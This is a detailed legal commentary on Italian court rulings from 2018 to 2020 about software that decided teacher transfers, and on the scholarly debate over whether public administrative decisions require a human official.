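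Teachers had submitted about 207,000 transfer applications. If an official spent ten minutes on each, the work would take some 34,500 hours, or a year for about twenty people. A national ministry could manage that, but ten minutes is only enough to check the forms. The placements also depend on one another. An official who corrects one teacher's score may give her a post that the program had given to someone else, who then takes a third teacher's post, and so on. Somebody would therefore have to run the program again after any correction. A ministry could satisfy the court fairly easily if officials only had to verify the inputs and answer objections before adopting the program's list, but it could hardly do so if they had to work out each placement themselves. The wording about dominating the software suggests a requirement somewhere in between.

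Galetta and Corvalán approved of the 2018 rulings but wondered why nobody applied the same reasoning to speed cameras and the fines that follow. Maglione answers that the camera establishes one technical fact, while an official imposes the fine and may refuse, giving reasons, if the device certainly malfunctioned. He adds that traffic fines come under a separate 1981 law and that Law 241/1990 does not apply to them. Maglione's distinction is legally sound, but it depends on officials actually examining the evidence before they issue a fine.

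The jurist Otranto, also cited by Maglione, doubts that they always will. Even where a program only makes a proposal, the official's freedom to depart from it may become purely theoretical. An official with hundreds of files has a strong incentive to accept the proposal, and has to write an explanation only when disagreeing with it. The strict version of the principle does not solve this problem, because its test is who is formally in charge of the investigation, and it gives a court no way to measure how much investigating that person did.

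In its appeal, the ministry contested this reasoning by describing the algorithm as simply the mathematical transposition of its own directives, applied by computer. On this view, officials had done their thinking in advance, when they wrote the rules, and the program was only an instrument. The section had already rejected a version of this argument in the 2017 access case. The Lazio judges did not accept that writing a general rule amounted to investigating an individual case.

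### What the teachers obtained

The court annulled the decisions that the claimants had challenged. In no. 6606, for example, it annulled the ministry's decisions to move the teachers to territorial areas that they had not requested, or had requested only as a last resort, and ordered the authority to carry out the judgment. It left each side to pay its own costs because the legal questions were delicate and new.

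The court did not say how the ministry should proceed. The ministry had to decide the placements again, and on the court's reasoning an official had to examine each claimant's situation, consider what the teacher had to say, and explain the new placement. The court did not guarantee anyone a particular school.

The ministry appealed against no. 9230 and asked the Council of State to suspend the ruling. The Council refused on 10 May 2019, so the ministry had to comply while the appeal was pending. According to the Council, by December the ministry had carried out the ruling in a way that satisfied the claimants' demands. Four claimants asked to leave the case, saying that they had already received the transfers they wanted, and not because of the ruling, so it is uncertain how many teachers owed their new posts to it. The Council's decision does not mention any rerun of the national round,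 so as far as the case shows, the remedy reached only those who had sued.

### The same line after April 2019

On 8 April 2019, in the Bari teachers' case about the hiring plan, the Council of State held that an authority may in principle use a procedure in which software leads directly to the decision. But the Lazio section continued to apply its own rule.

| Date | Judgment | Position on software that decides |
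|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2018 | TAR Lazio, nos. 9224 to 9230 | Unlawful |
| 8 April 2019 | Council of State, no. 2270 | Lawful in principle, under conditions |
| 19 April 2019 | TAR Lazio, no. 5139 | Unlawful |
| 27 May 2019 | TAR Lazio, no. 6606 | Unlawful |
| 28 May 2019 | TAR Lazio, no. 6688 | Unlawful |
| 13 September 2019 | TAR Lazio, nos. 10963 and 10964 | Unlawful |

The best known of the later judgments is no. 6606, which three judges decided on 21 May, six weeks after the Council's ruling. They stated that the section had already settled a similar question in no. 9224 and that they adopted that decision *in toto*. They quoted it at length and concluded that the claim was "therefore" well founded, without examining the program or the individual placements. The editors of La Nuova Procedura Civile noted that the Council of State seemed to take a partly contrary view, which the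 judges did not address.

Maglione finds it curious that the section did not follow the Council of State's ruling in no. 2270. The section had no formal duty to do so, because a Council of State ruling in one case does not bind a TAR in another, and no. 2270 concerned different teachers and a different procedure. Eleven days before the judges met, the Council had also refused to suspend no. 9230, the section's leading judgment. That refusal did not settle the legal principle, but it meant that no. 9230 was still in force when the section repeated it.

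Ferrara considers the contrast between the two courts "more apparent than real", since both wanted judges to be able to scrutinise how an authority exercises its power. He has a point about the results, because the teachers won in both courts. But the Council encouraged authorities to let software decide in suitable cases, while the Lazio section held that even perfect software may not do so, and an authority planning its next mass procedure in the summer of 2019 could not have followed both.

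Judgment no. 6688, published a day after no. 6606, was no less critical of the algorithm. Nicotra and Varone quote its description of an entirely impersonal mechanism without any capacity to evaluate individual cases, which is worded practically the same as in no. 9224. They also list it, with nos. 5139 and 10963, among the judgments that found the use of the algorithm unlawful, in particular because of the duty to give reasons.

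Some commentators have made the strict line look shorter than it was. Filodiritto places the Council's ruling no. 2270 a few months after no. 6606 and describes a U-turn, although the Council had ruled first. Maglione mentions only one strict judgment after the Council's intervention, because he dates nos. 10963 and 10964 to September 2018. That date is implausible because the court numbers its judgments in sequence through the year and had reached only no. 9230 on 10 September 2018. It would have had to publish more than 1,700 judgments in three days. Tomassi gives the correct year, 2019, and quotes the same sentence about the impersonal mechanism from no. 10964. The section was therefore still repeating its reasoning a full year after first setting it out, and five months after the Council of State had taken a different approach.

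## The reasons for requiring a human official, and the objections

The Lazio judges gave several arguments for requiring a human official, without distinguishing between them. Some concern what a program can do, others what an authority owes the people it decides about, and one concerns what an administrative act is. Not all of them support the strict version of the principle. A ministry could answer some by publishing its code, and Parliament could answer others by passing a law.

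### Judging the individual case

An authority makes decisions about particular people, and whoever wrote the rule could not foresee all their circumstances. The court inferred that someone able to weigh those circumstances must examine each case, and it denied that a program can do so.

A points ranking hardly seems to need a human official. In 2017 the same section had treated placing teachers as a bound activity. Once an official has the scores, vacancies and preferences, there is no judgement left to make, and a computer will sort the list with fewer errors.

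Defenders of the rule reply that even a bound decision requires interpretation. The jurist Otranto, whom Maglione cites, gives the example of a competition for candidates "not over 40". One line of case law excludes candidates from the day after their fortieth birthday, and another admits them until they turn 41, so whoever writes the program has to choose between them. Somebody also has to establish the facts. Cavallo Perin (2020), in *Ragionando come se la digitalizzazione fosse data*, welcomes most uses of software in administration, but argues that a general rule always leaves at least the facts to be established in each case.

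Someone must choose between the two readings of the age limit, but they can do it once, before the program runs, and candidates of the same age will then receive the same treatment. The authority cannot settle in advance whether a particular certificate is genuine, or what to do about a situation that nobody imagined. The argument therefore supports having officials check doubtful facts and pick out unusual cases, but it does not show that they must work through all the others.

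People made the past decisions from which a machine learning system derives its rule, as Cavallo Perin also points out, but they were judging other people's cases.

The jurists Civitarese Matteucci and Torchia, in an essay that Maglione discusses, defend human judgement with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea of "practicable illegalities". People in large organisations sometimes depart slightly from an obsolete or awkward rule, and so protect something more important. An official might accept a form one day late from a teacher who was in hospital, while a program would reject it. But the same freedom allows an official to do a favour for a friend, and it would be odd for a court to require human officials because they sometimes break the rules. The Council of State later listed protection from negligent or dishonest officials among the advantages of automation.

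### A person to hear the other side

The right to take part in a procedure is of little use unless somebody listens and can change the outcome. D'Angelosante, another jurist whom Maglione cites, therefore speaks of a right to a personal interlocutor, which an authority infringes if it replaces the official with a machine.

One objection is that mass rankings offered little dialogue on paper either. A teacher in a paper-based transfer round would also have filled in a form, waited for a list and complained afterwards. The court compared the ministry's program with the procedure the law describes, not the one teachers were used to. It was entitled to, since past neglect does not excuse an authority from its duties. But the comparison makes the software look responsible for a loss of dialogue that may have happened long before the software was introduced.

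Cavallo Perin proposes a way to keep both the software and the dialogue. The authority would treat the program's output as a draft and send it to the people affected for comment. An official would then have to either confirm the result and explain why the comments did not change it, depart from it and give reasons, or correct the algorithm. He compares this to the "notice and comment" procedures that some regulators already use. He bases the proposal on the provisions of Law 241/1990 on notice, combined with the right to human intervention in Article 22 of the GDPR.

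In the school transfers, the ministry could have told a teacher that the program had provisionally placed her in Milan, and she could have pointed to a free post in Bari. Officials would have needed to read only the replies. Because one correction can set off others, the ministry would have had to stop after a round or two, but teachers would still have had more of a hearing than a published list gives them. This procedure would probably fail under the strict version, because the program would have carried out most of the investigation before any official looked at a case.

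Maglione thinks participation matters for a deeper reason. He builds on Feliciano Benvenuti, who described the procedure as the place where a decision takes shape and citizens share in exercising public power. If that is right, the rules on participation help make the power legitimate. An authority that hands the investigation and decision to a program is then using a new kind of power, which needs its own procedural rules.

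Maglione therefore criticises the Lazio court's reasoning as too broad, because it would defeat even a statute that authorised automated decisions. He also thinks the court understated the defect in the transfers by treating them as an unlawful use of an existing power. He tentatively proposes that it should have declared them void under Article 21-septies of Law 241/1990 instead of annulling them. A void act never has any legal force, so that ruling could have cast doubt on the posts of thousands of teachers who were happy with theirs.

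### Reasons that people can follow

The court also relied on the duty to give reasons, which allows the person affected, and then a judge, to check a decision.

This supports disclosure more than a ban. A published rule may be clearer than the reasoning of an official, who can use a formula such as "having considered all the circumstances" instead of explaining the decision. A deterministic program can record each condition it applied, for instance that no post in Bari was left for an applicant with 80 points and that Milan was the next province on her list.

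Cavallo Perin makes this point more bluntly, arguing that if a program can work out the decision, programmers can also make it produce the reasons. He adds that Italian law already tolerates decisions without reasons, because it sometimes treats an authority's failure to answer an application in time as a decision. This comparison is weaker, because Parliament chose to give silence that effect, and under the general rule in Article 20 of Law 241/1990 silence grants what the applicant asked for. A teacher who has to move across the country needs an explanation much more than an applicant whose request has been granted.

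He also denies that human decisions were ever very transparent. Analysing past cases with an algorithm can reveal prejudices that affected them. He cites the American dispute over COMPAS, software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, and argues that such a tool shows how opaque earlier human choices were. This may help people who study the system, but it does little for someone whose own case is decided with the same prejudice.

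Coglianese and Lehr, two American scholars whom Maglione cites, distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets people look inside an authority, from "reasoned transparency", which gives them the reasons for its actions. Disclosing source code provides the first but not necessarily the second. According to Maglione, Civitarese Matteucci criticised the 2017 access ruling on this point in *Umano troppo umano* (2019), because the court did not see it as a problem that the official who uses a program and the citizen it affects usually cannot read its code.

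Maglione would require more than a plain description or the code alone, because a teacher checking a placement needs to know the program's instructions, the data entered for each person involved and the steps that led to the result. He suggests that access to the code should be part of the reasons for the decision, and that people should be able to see it during the procedure, while they can still influence the outcome.

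He recognises that such a duty could exclude some machine learning systems, because it is not always possible to reconstruct how they reached a result. Cavallo Perin is more hopeful. He thinks that if the authority disclosed the cases the system had learned from, lawyers could work out the real ground of a decision by comparing facts with outcomes, as they have long done with judgments. The idea is attractive for a few dozen cases, but it would be much harder to apply to tens of thousands. The duty to give reasons may therefore justify a ban on systems that nobody can explain, but the school software could be explained, at least in principle.

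### Someone who answers for the decision

Ragone argues in *Principio antropocentrico, riserva di umanità e decisione algoritmica* that the legitimacy of a legal decision in a constitutional democracy depends on a responsible person who can give reasons for it and answer for it. A program can do neither, so a person has to make the decision.

But whoever adopts the program can be held responsible, and the teachers readily identified a defendant. Italian law treats what an official does in office as the act of the authority itself, a doctrine called organic identification. Maglione regards it as practically undisputed that an automated decision also counts as an act of the authority with the power to take it.

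Damages are more difficult, because a claimant normally has to prove fault and no individual made the decision. The scholars Maglione surveys offer several solutions:

- Masucci favours strict liability, under which the authority pays without proof of fault.
- Viola would extend the civil code's rule on dangerous activities.
- Marongiu would hold the official responsible for the written specification, and the programmer for any departure from it.

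None of these requires a person to decide each case.

The reply is that compensation is only part of answering for a decision. The person responsible should also be able to explain the decision and correct it, and a senior manager who approved the software may know nothing about the teacher it sent to Milan. Civitarese Matteucci and Torchia similarly argue in their joint essay that, with automation, people stop being responsible for exercising judgement and accountability becomes a matter of how the technology works.

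A person responsible for software's output can be held to account for its errors but may not catch them, as shown by a case Stefano Rossa describes in *Architetture giuridiche per la transizione digitale*, a 2026 collection edited by de Belvis. A pupil had challenged her school's refusal to let her move up a year. Her lawyer cited precedents found with an AI search tool, but they concerned unrelated matters such as town planning and reception centres. In October 2025 the TAR for Lombardy dismissed the claim and reported the lawyer to the bar. It held that whoever signs a court document is responsible for it, whether they wrote it themselves or used assistants or AI, and that a lawyer must check what such tools produce.

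Rossa reads the ruling as confirming that a human must control automated work. The ruling also shows that a signature ensures someone can be held responsible, but not that anyone has checked the work. This also applies when the official in charge signs whatever the program proposes. The argument from responsibility is therefore strongest where the official has the time, knowledge and authority to reach a different result.

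### Human will and the anthropomorphic principle

An older tradition in Italian legal scholarship describes the administrative act as a declaration of will, much like a private person's decision to sign a contract. A machine has no will, so on this view an act lacks an essential element if software alone determines its content.

The Spanish jurist Martín Delgado, whom Maglione quotes, answers that the will behind an administrative act has always been a "procedural will" rather than the will of a natural person. It exists when an authority applies a legal rule to serve the general interest, and a person or a machine can carry out that process. With automation, people do the thinking earlier, when they set the rules. The ministry defended its program in much the same way.

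Martín Delgado is surely right that the law does not require a particular state of mind. A permit is valid even if the official who signed it privately thought it a mistake. It is less clear that writing the rules amounts to deciding every case. Cavallo Perin rejects the idea that software fully expresses an authority's will, because somebody still has to establish the facts. Maglione relies on the 2017 finding that the program itself gave the decision its specific content. Before it ran, nobody at the ministry had decided, or could have predicted, where a particular teacher would go.

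Civitarese Matteucci avoids the question of what a will is. His "anthropomorphic principle", as Maglione describes it, is that when the law gives a public body the power to decide, it implies that the body's decisions must be traceable to an intentional human act, "unless otherwise provided". Civitarese Matteucci finds support in the rules on the official in charge and in policy documents such as AGID's 2018 white paper on AI. He derives from the principle a legal preference for human decisions, under which an authority that holds a power still needs a rule allowing it to automate that power.

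The words "unless otherwise provided" make this very different from the Lazio court's position, which seems to bind Parliament too. For Civitarese Matteucci, a clear legal mandate is enough, and requiring one avoids what he calls a "sterile dispute" between humanity and robotics. He proposes that Parliament set minimum rules for all automated decisions and leave the choice of procedures to more specific rules, which could reflect how each authority works.

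One can object that the preference for humans is a historical accident. When Parliament passed Law 241 in 1990, an authority could hardly have handed a whole procedure over to software, so Parliament may have assumed a human official without choosing one. Carloni (2020), in *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, finds that neither this law nor the Digital Administration Code settles the matter. The code encourages authorities to digitise their procedures fully but never expressly authorises automated decisions.

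That silence could support either side, but Civitarese Matteucci has the better case. Somebody has to decide how the right to a hearing, or the role of the official in charge, should work when no official handles the file, and if Parliament does not, each ministry will decide for itself. The drawback is that a town that wants to automate its nursery fee waivers would have to wait for a rule that permits it.

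### Why accuracy made no difference

A public authority can usually defend a new tool by showing that it works, but the strict version of the principle did not allow this defence, because the court had ruled out even perfect software. If the ministry had tested its program on 10,000 old applications and found that it made two mistakes where officials had made 200, the result would not have helped its case.

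Some of the reasons for the rule would apply even if the program never made a mistake. A teacher may deserve a hearing and an explanation even when the result is correct, just as someone who is plainly guilty still deserves a trial. The need for a legal mandate does not depend on accuracy either.

The argument about individual cases is different because it concerns ability. The court thought that programs miss things that officials notice. But a truly perfect program would notice an expired certificate and ask for a new one. Perhaps the judges meant only that perfect calculation cannot make up for missing facts, which is a more modest claim. However, they wrote that software could "never" take the official's place, and anyone planning a new system would have had to assume that they meant it.

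Law 241/1990 itself sometimes treats a correct result as enough. Under Article 21-octies, a court does not annul a bound decision for a breach of procedural rules if its content clearly could not have been different. Maglione replies that, on the prevailing interpretation, this provision concerns the claimant's interest in suing. She gains nothing from an annulment that leads to the same decision, but the authority has still broken the rules. On this reading the duty remains, but she has no remedy for its breach. A better answer, based on the Lazio court's reasoning, is that the provision excuses faults in a procedure and so may not apply if the ministry carried out no administrative activity at all.

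Critics see the rule as hostile to technology because of the clause about perfection. Even Maglione, who agrees with much of the reasoning, calls this line of cases "anti-algorithmic". Cavallo Perin writes that "antimodernist" thinking has always accompanied sudden technological change, and he sees it again in the response to artificial intelligence. He thinks it also harms lawyers, who give up the chance to influence how the systems work if they simply insist that humans come first. In his view, their training in comparing and classifying cases would suit them well to that task.

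Ferrara disagrees, finding the court's insistence on a human investigation clear, profound and entirely convincing. He warns that people can welcome new technology as uncritically as others reject it. The charge of hostility is partly unfair, because the judges let officials use software as an aid, but it is fair when applied to the perfection clause, since no test result or improvement in the technology could have changed the outcome.

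### The reservation of humanity

Giovanni Gallone has developed the fullest defence of a human role on grounds other than accuracy. He set it out in a 2023 book on administrative functions and applied it to the courts in *Riserva di umanità, intelligenza artificiale e funzione giurisdizionale alla luce dell'IA Act* (Gallone 2024). He uses "reservation of humanity" to mean a legal sphere that belongs exclusively to humans and that the law may not reduce.

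Gallone starts from Article 2 of the Constitution, which protects the inviolable rights of the person. He argues that it rules out giving a machine the same value as a human being, and that human dignity therefore requires a person to make the decisions in public administration, as in the courts. He cites the constitutional lawyer Longo, who warns that letting a machine decide about people risks treating them as objects. On this view, software should have only a "weak" serving function, supporting people without replacing them.

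This defence is stronger than most of the Lazio court's arguments. It does not depend on what programs will be unable to do, so it would still hold if they improved. It also explains why a correct decision might still wrong somebody. Gallone is concerned above all with the moment of decision, so on this view an official could leave much more of the investigation to software than the court allowed.

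The dignity argument has limits, though, because dignity is not equally at stake in every decision. Cavallo Perin mentions traffic lights and driverless metros as examples of machines already doing what people once did, and few drivers feel that a red light treats them as an object. The same is probably true of a parent whose nursery fee a program waives after checking her income. A teacher who has to leave her family has a stronger complaint, but the theory needs a way to distinguish the two cases.

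Gallone also wants people to keep what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the power to "decide to decide". But in the passage Gallone quotes, Floridi accepts that people may give up control when something important, such as effectiveness, outweighs the loss, as long as they can take it back. A ministry that chose to automate its transfers and could return to manual placement at any time might meet that condition.

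The Constitution also gives more support for requiring a human judge than for requiring a human official. It describes judges as people who are appointed by competition, cannot be removed and are subject only to the law. Some scholars read the right to one's "natural" judge as a right not to have an artificial one. Gallone argues that the administration, too, consists of people and exists for people, but the provisions he cites, Articles 97 and following, do not give officials the independence that judges have.

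Rossa uses the term "reservation of humanity" in a more practical sense, equating it with non-exclusivity, the requirement that a human be able to check, confirm or reject an automated decision. A human official must make the final decision, may depart from what the system proposes and bears the responsibility. He compares this official to a rugby referee, who can ask a video official what happened but remains the lead decision-maker.

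The comparison works because somebody can watch the replay. With a "black box", a system that not even its programmer fully understands, the official may see only the result. Rossa acknowledges that people can verify a result only if they can reconstruct how the system reached it, so he combines the human role with duties of transparency and non-discrimination. Without an explanation, the reservation of humanity would have a person sign a decision that they could not judge.

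### Germany's narrower rule

German law shows how a legislature can let software decide without letting it decide everything. The country has had a general law on administrative procedure since 1976. According to Buoso, in *La pubblica amministrazione in Germania nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*, Parliament added section 35a in 2016 as part of a reform of tax procedure, and the section took effect at the start of 2017. An authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if:

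- a legal provision allows it;
- the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment", meaning room for its own judgement about whether the facts fit a legal term.

Buoso reports that, according to the parliamentary papers, the section was meant to make clear that a fully automated act is an administrative act in the legal sense, to confine full automation to suitable procedures, and to leave the choice of those procedures to the legislature. The section came about almost by accident, because German federal lawmakers try to keep the rules on tax, social benefits and general administration parallel, and so they extended a change made for the tax offices to the other two areas. Some commentators think they did this too hastily.

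The ministry's transfers would have met the second condition, if the 2017 ruling was right that placing teachers is a bound activity. They would probably have failed the first, because the closest thing to a legal mandate was the 1993 rule on automated systems, which did not name any procedure as suitable. The teachers could therefore also have won under a German-style rule, but Parliament could have authorised the next round.

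This would meet the concern behind the anthropomorphic principle, since software could decide only with a legal mandate. It would also keep officials in charge wherever there are interests to weigh. Maglione argues, however, that even a simple if/then program can handle a discretionary decision, provided the authority has first gathered the interests at stake and fixed its criteria. A town could decide in advance to allow café tables wherever two metres of pavement remain free, and the program would then only apply that rule. Otranto objects that this prevents the authority from considering what emerges in the individual case, such as a neighbour who needs more room for a wheelchair. Buoso herself thinks section 35a could be read more broadly than its cautious wording suggests.

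It is also hard to say when a procedure is fully automated. In several cases in 2020 and 2021, people who had to pay the German broadcasting fee argued that the automated demands breached section 35a. Buoso notes that the courts did not apply that section, but treated the automation as partial and relied on an older provision about electronic acts. An authority can avoid the stricter conditions if a court accepts that people still play some part.

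Section 35a does not guarantee a hearing or an explanation either. Section 28 of the same law allows an authority to omit the hearing when it issues acts with the help of automatic equipment, and section 39 allows it to leave out the reasons if the individual case does not call for them. The 2016 reform did add an important safeguard in section 24, which requires the authority to take into account facts that someone reports if they matter in that person's case and the automated process would not have found them. The teacher with the expired certificate could benefit from this only if she knew that something was wrong.

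A narrower Italian rule would therefore have needed stronger rights to be heard and to be given reasons than the German law provides, but with them it could have met most of the Lazio court's concerns about bound decisions. The court could not write such a rule itself, but it could have annulled the transfers on the grounds that no law had allowed software to decide them and nobody had explained the results. That would have given the teachers the same remedy and left Parliament free to decide whether software should decide future transfers.

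## How the Council of State relaxed the rule in 2019 and 2020

From April 2019 the Council of State allowed authorities to let software decide without a law authorising it, departing from both the Lazio court's approach and the German one. It also set conditions, which the education ministry had not met, so the teachers kept winning, though largely for different reasons than before.

### Automation the Council had already accepted

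The sixth section of the Council of State, which decided the school appeals, had held a quarter of a century earlier that authorities could lawfully use computerised procedures. In those rulings, from October 1994 and February 1995 (nos. 1561 and 152), it added that a machine could be more objective and impartial than a person at repetitive work because it does not lose concentration. Previti, in *Regulation Issues of Algorithmic Administrative Decisions*, quotes the rulings as a sign that some judges shared the hopes behind the 1993 rule on automated information systems.

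Legislation had also authorised automation in a few narrow areas, including two that involve almost no discretion. A decree of December 1989 let town halls issue registry certificates automatically, with a printed copy of the mayor's signature. Under a 2010 decree that Galetta and D'Ancona describe, the one-stop office for businesses checks that a declaration is complete and then automatically issues a receipt.

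Judgment no. 5035 of 30 November 2016 concerned a more delicate task. The culture ministry divides a fund for the performing arts among applicants by means of complicated formulas that draw on many kinds of data. According to Galetta and D'Ancona, the Council found this method fully legitimate. It treated the formulas as an exercise of technical discretion, meaning an assessment that relies on specialist criteria, which judges review only within limits. A theatre could presumably have challenged a formula that made no sense, but not one that merely gave audience numbers more weight than the theatre would have liked. (The decree they cite for the formulas dates from July 2017, so the judgment must have dealt with an earlier version.)

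Filippo Patroni Griffi, who led the Council during the school appeals, published an essay on "robotic" decisions in August 2018, about two weeks before the Lazio court's first strict rulings. *Algoritmico, troppo algoritmico* (Laviola, 2020) quotes his conclusion that the administration could reasonably use such decisions in many sectors, with caution, an adapted form of judicial review and probably common European rules. The Council's 2019 judgments took much the same position.

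### The hiring plan: judgment no. 2270

On 8 April 2019 the Council ruled on the Bari teachers' appeal against the TAR for Lazio's 2016 dismissal of their claim (judgment no. 12026). It was therefore not reviewing the strict version of the principle, and it did not mention the strict rulings of 2018.

By then the Bari teachers already had better posts. In August 2017 the sixth section had ordered the ministry, as an interim measure, to reconsider their cases "with precision and rigour", without relying on automated processing, and to offer them vacant local posts that suited their experience and ranking. The ministry complied, and in the 2018/2019 school year all of them were working in upper-secondary schools.

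The Consiglio di Stato nevertheless opened judgment no. 2270 (2019) by defending automation. It considered automation particularly useful for serial or standardised procedures, in which an authority handles many applications, the data are certain and objectively verifiable, and nobody has to exercise discretion. It put the hiring plan in this category. In such cases, the court said, authorities should generally be encouraged to use automated procedures that lead directly to the final decision, because they save time and exclude negligence or dishonesty by officials.

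The Council based these decisions on Article 97 of the Constitution, which the Lazio court had used to reach the opposite result. It read the article as imposing a duty to achieve public aims with less time and money, and described sorting applications without human intervention as a proper way to fulfil that duty.

The Council then had to explain where the human decision had gone, and it located it in the writing of the rule. An algorithm, on this account, is a general administrative rule that people have written in mathematical form and that the machine merely applies, even if it does so alone. Several things follow:

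- The rule must respect the same principles as any other administrative rule, such as publicity, reasonableness and proportionality.
- The authority cannot leave any discretion to the software. It must weigh the interests beforehand, while it is designing the program.
- The program must contain a reasonable solution for every possible case, however improbable.
- The authority must keep testing and updating it, above all if it uses machine learning.

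The third requirement is very demanding, because no designer can foresee every case like that of a teacher whose certificate expired while she was in hospital. One reasonable solution would be to send unforeseen cases to an official. That would bring a person back into the procedure exactly where the Lazio court thought one was needed, but the Council of State did not suggest it.

The Council of State still imposed two safeguards. The algorithm must be knowable, in a stronger sense than ordinary transparency requires, because the rule is not written in legal language. People must be able to find out who wrote the program, how they developed it, how it reaches a decision, which priorities it follows and which data it treats as relevant. The authority must do more than hand over the code. It must also explain the technical formula by translating it into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens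 and judges can understand it. This requirement answers Civitarese Matteucci's criticism of the 2017 access ruling.

The second safeguard is full judicial review. A judge must be able to examine how the authority built the program, how it entered and managed the data, whether the data were valid, and whether the rule itself is logical and reasonable. This is much broader than the limited review of the arts formulas in 2016. The Council explained that a judge may be the first human to carry out assessments that the program made automatically.

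The ministry failed the first test because nobody could understand why highly ranked teachers had done worse than colleagues ranked below them. The Council held that this alone invalidated the procedure, and it found a breach of the principles of impartiality, publicity and transparency. The teachers therefore did not have to prove that the program contained an error.

The judges also thought the software had probably gone wrong. They pointed to the "paradoxical" result that teachers with many years of service had received posts hundreds of kilometres from home while less qualified colleagues got the posts they had asked for. This seemed to them to conflict with the order of preference that Law 107/2015 required the ministry to follow. The sequence of phases B and C could have produced the same result without a fault in the code, but the Council had already described the plan as a single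 procedure, because teachers had filed one application for both phases and all the contracts had the same legal starting date. On that view, the ministry could hardly blame the order of the phases, which it had to reconcile with the ranking.

The Council found indirect confirmation in the new posts that the ministry had given the teachers after the interim order. This evidence is weak because the ministry was obeying a court, and a post that was free in Bari in 2018 may not have been free in 2015. The finding that nobody could explain the results did not depend on this evidence.

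The Council allowed the appeal, confirmed the teachers in their local posts and ordered the ministry to pay €6,000 in costs. The teachers obtained more than the claimants before the Lazio court, who had won an annulment and a promise of a fresh decision.

### Marking answer sheets

Another section of the Council, the fourth, applied a similar idea in October 2019 to the automated marking of answer sheets in a public competition (judgment no. 7005). As Galetta and D'Ancona report, it held that such marking leaves no margin for evaluation and is therefore "radically different" from the work of a commission that compares candidates' original papers. The section also saw automation as a safeguard in itself, because it protects anonymity.

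Marking answer sheets is probably the easiest case for automation. The right answers are fixed before the exam, every candidate can check the result against the key, and there are no personal circumstances to discuss. A transfer round is harder to automate than marking answer sheets but easier than marking essays.

### The transfers: the judgments of December 2019

On 5 December 2019 the Council heard the ministry's appeal against judgment no. 9230 of 2018, which contained the strict version of the rule and called for an official to be *dominus* of the procedure. The Council decided the appeal in no. 8472, published on 13 December with two companion judgments, nos. 8473 and 8474.

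The Consiglio di Stato also ruled against the ministry. The annulment in no. 9230 had rested on two grounds. The Consiglio di Stato accepted the Lazio court's reasoning on the unequal treatment of support teachers. It also upheld the result on the algorithm, "but with different reasoning".

The Council of State disagreed with most of what the Lazio judges had said about software. It held that an authority cannot be expected to apply the whole of Law 241/1990 indiscriminately to automated procedures, because the law predates this technology, and that rigidly applying all its minor rules would not remove the dangers. The Council called the Orwellian reference well known and worthy of appreciation, but said that the subject needed an unemotional approach and a new balance between people and machines, which might differ from one field to another. It added that the official in charge quite obviously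 cannot be a machine unless a law expressly provides for it.

The Council also rejected the ministry's defence that the algorithm only put the ministry's own directives into mathematical form. In the Council's view, this defence assumed that whatever the program did was lawful. An authority must always prove that the program's operations comply with the law and explain them in technical terms, at least by setting out the instructions it gave and how the software worked, as far as anyone can reconstruct this. The ministry had done neither.

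The Court of Cassation, the highest ordinary court, has since required something comparable for traffic fines. Galetta and D'Ancona cite its May 2023 ruling that authorities may rely on automatic detection only if the device has technical approval. Approving a type of speed camera once is much easier than explaining where a program has sent each of several thousand teachers, but in both cases the authority has to justify relying on the machine.

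Judgment no. 8472 is closer to the April precedent than the Council suggested. The Council distinguished the two cases by saying that the teachers in the earlier one had proved individual breaches of the law, whereas in no. 8472 the lack of transparency made the method itself defective. That overstates the April finding. The judges had written only that the results "appear" to conflict with Law 107/2015, and they had already treated the lack of an explanation as sufficient.

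In April the judges presented automation as a guarantee of impartiality. In December they still encouraged it, but warned that algorithms acquire an undeserved "aura of neutrality". People choose the criteria and decide which data to collect and how to arrange them, and those choices reflect their values, whether or not they are aware of it.

### Discretionary decisions

In the December judgments, the Council went further than in no. 2270 in one respect, as it now saw no reason, in principle or in practice, to confine algorithms to bound decisions. It doubted whether the distinction between bound and discretionary decisions still held, since every exercise of public power involves at least some checking of facts and aims. It said that bound decisions will offer more scope for automation, but that discretionary ones, especially those involving technical discretion, can "in the abstract" benefit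 as well.

Judgment no. 881 of 4 February 2020 took the same position, and by then it was the section's settled view.

This appears to conflict with the statement in April that an authority cannot hand discretion to software. The two are compatible if the software only helps with a discretionary decision, or if the authority exercises its discretion when it sets the criteria, as with the two-metre rule for café tables. The Council did not say which it meant.

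The judges described the transfers as a procedure based on objective criteria and free of discretion, so their remarks about discretionary decisions did not affect the outcome. In Previti's view, the recent acceptance of automation concerns deterministic processes, and more advanced AI tools are still a long way from full acceptance in Italian law. The Council had mentioned deep learning in April, but only to say that such systems need constant testing. The courts had not yet had to decide whether an authority may refuse someone a permit because of how a machine learning system classified their land.

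### Knowability and non-discrimination

In no. 8472 the Council gathered its requirements into the principles of knowability, non-exclusivity and non-discrimination, which it presented as part of European law. Laviola notes that the constitutional lawyer Andrea Simoncini had listed the same three principles in an article earlier that year.

The GDPR was now a further source of the knowability principle. Under Articles 13 and 14, whoever processes personal data must tell people about automated decision-making and, at least when the process is fully automated, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets people request this information, even after the decision. The Council added that the authority, too, must understand its own program. It also rejected software firms' confidentiality claims, reasoning that a company that supplies its product for use in exercising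 public power accepts the transparency this requires.

A small example shows why the Council wanted authorities to disclose the program's priorities. According to Orecchioni, a commentator on school law cited by Laviola, the ministry's technicians had set the transfer program to consider preferences before scores. Suppose Milan and Bari each have one post. Carla has 110 points and wants Milan. Anna has 100 points and wants Milan, with Bari as her second choice. Bruno has 60 points and wants Bari.

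If the program assigns posts by score, Carla gets Milan, Anna gets Bari and Bruno gets neither. If it goes by preference, it considers everyone's first choice first, so Carla beats Anna to Milan and Bruno takes Bari unopposed. By the time the program reaches Anna's second choice, Bari has gone to Bruno, who has 40 points fewer. Both versions work correctly, but someone made a policy choice between them, and Anna cannot challenge that choice, or even tell that it hurt her, unless the ministry discloses it.

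The judges linked knowability to the right to good administration in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They cited Article 42, which concerns access to EU documents, and some commentaries repeat the mistake. As Laviola notes, the right is in Article 41. That article includes the right to a hearing before an unfavourable decision, the right to see one's file and the authority's duty to give reasons. It is addressed to the EU's own institutions, so it can guide an Italian ministry but does not directly bind it.

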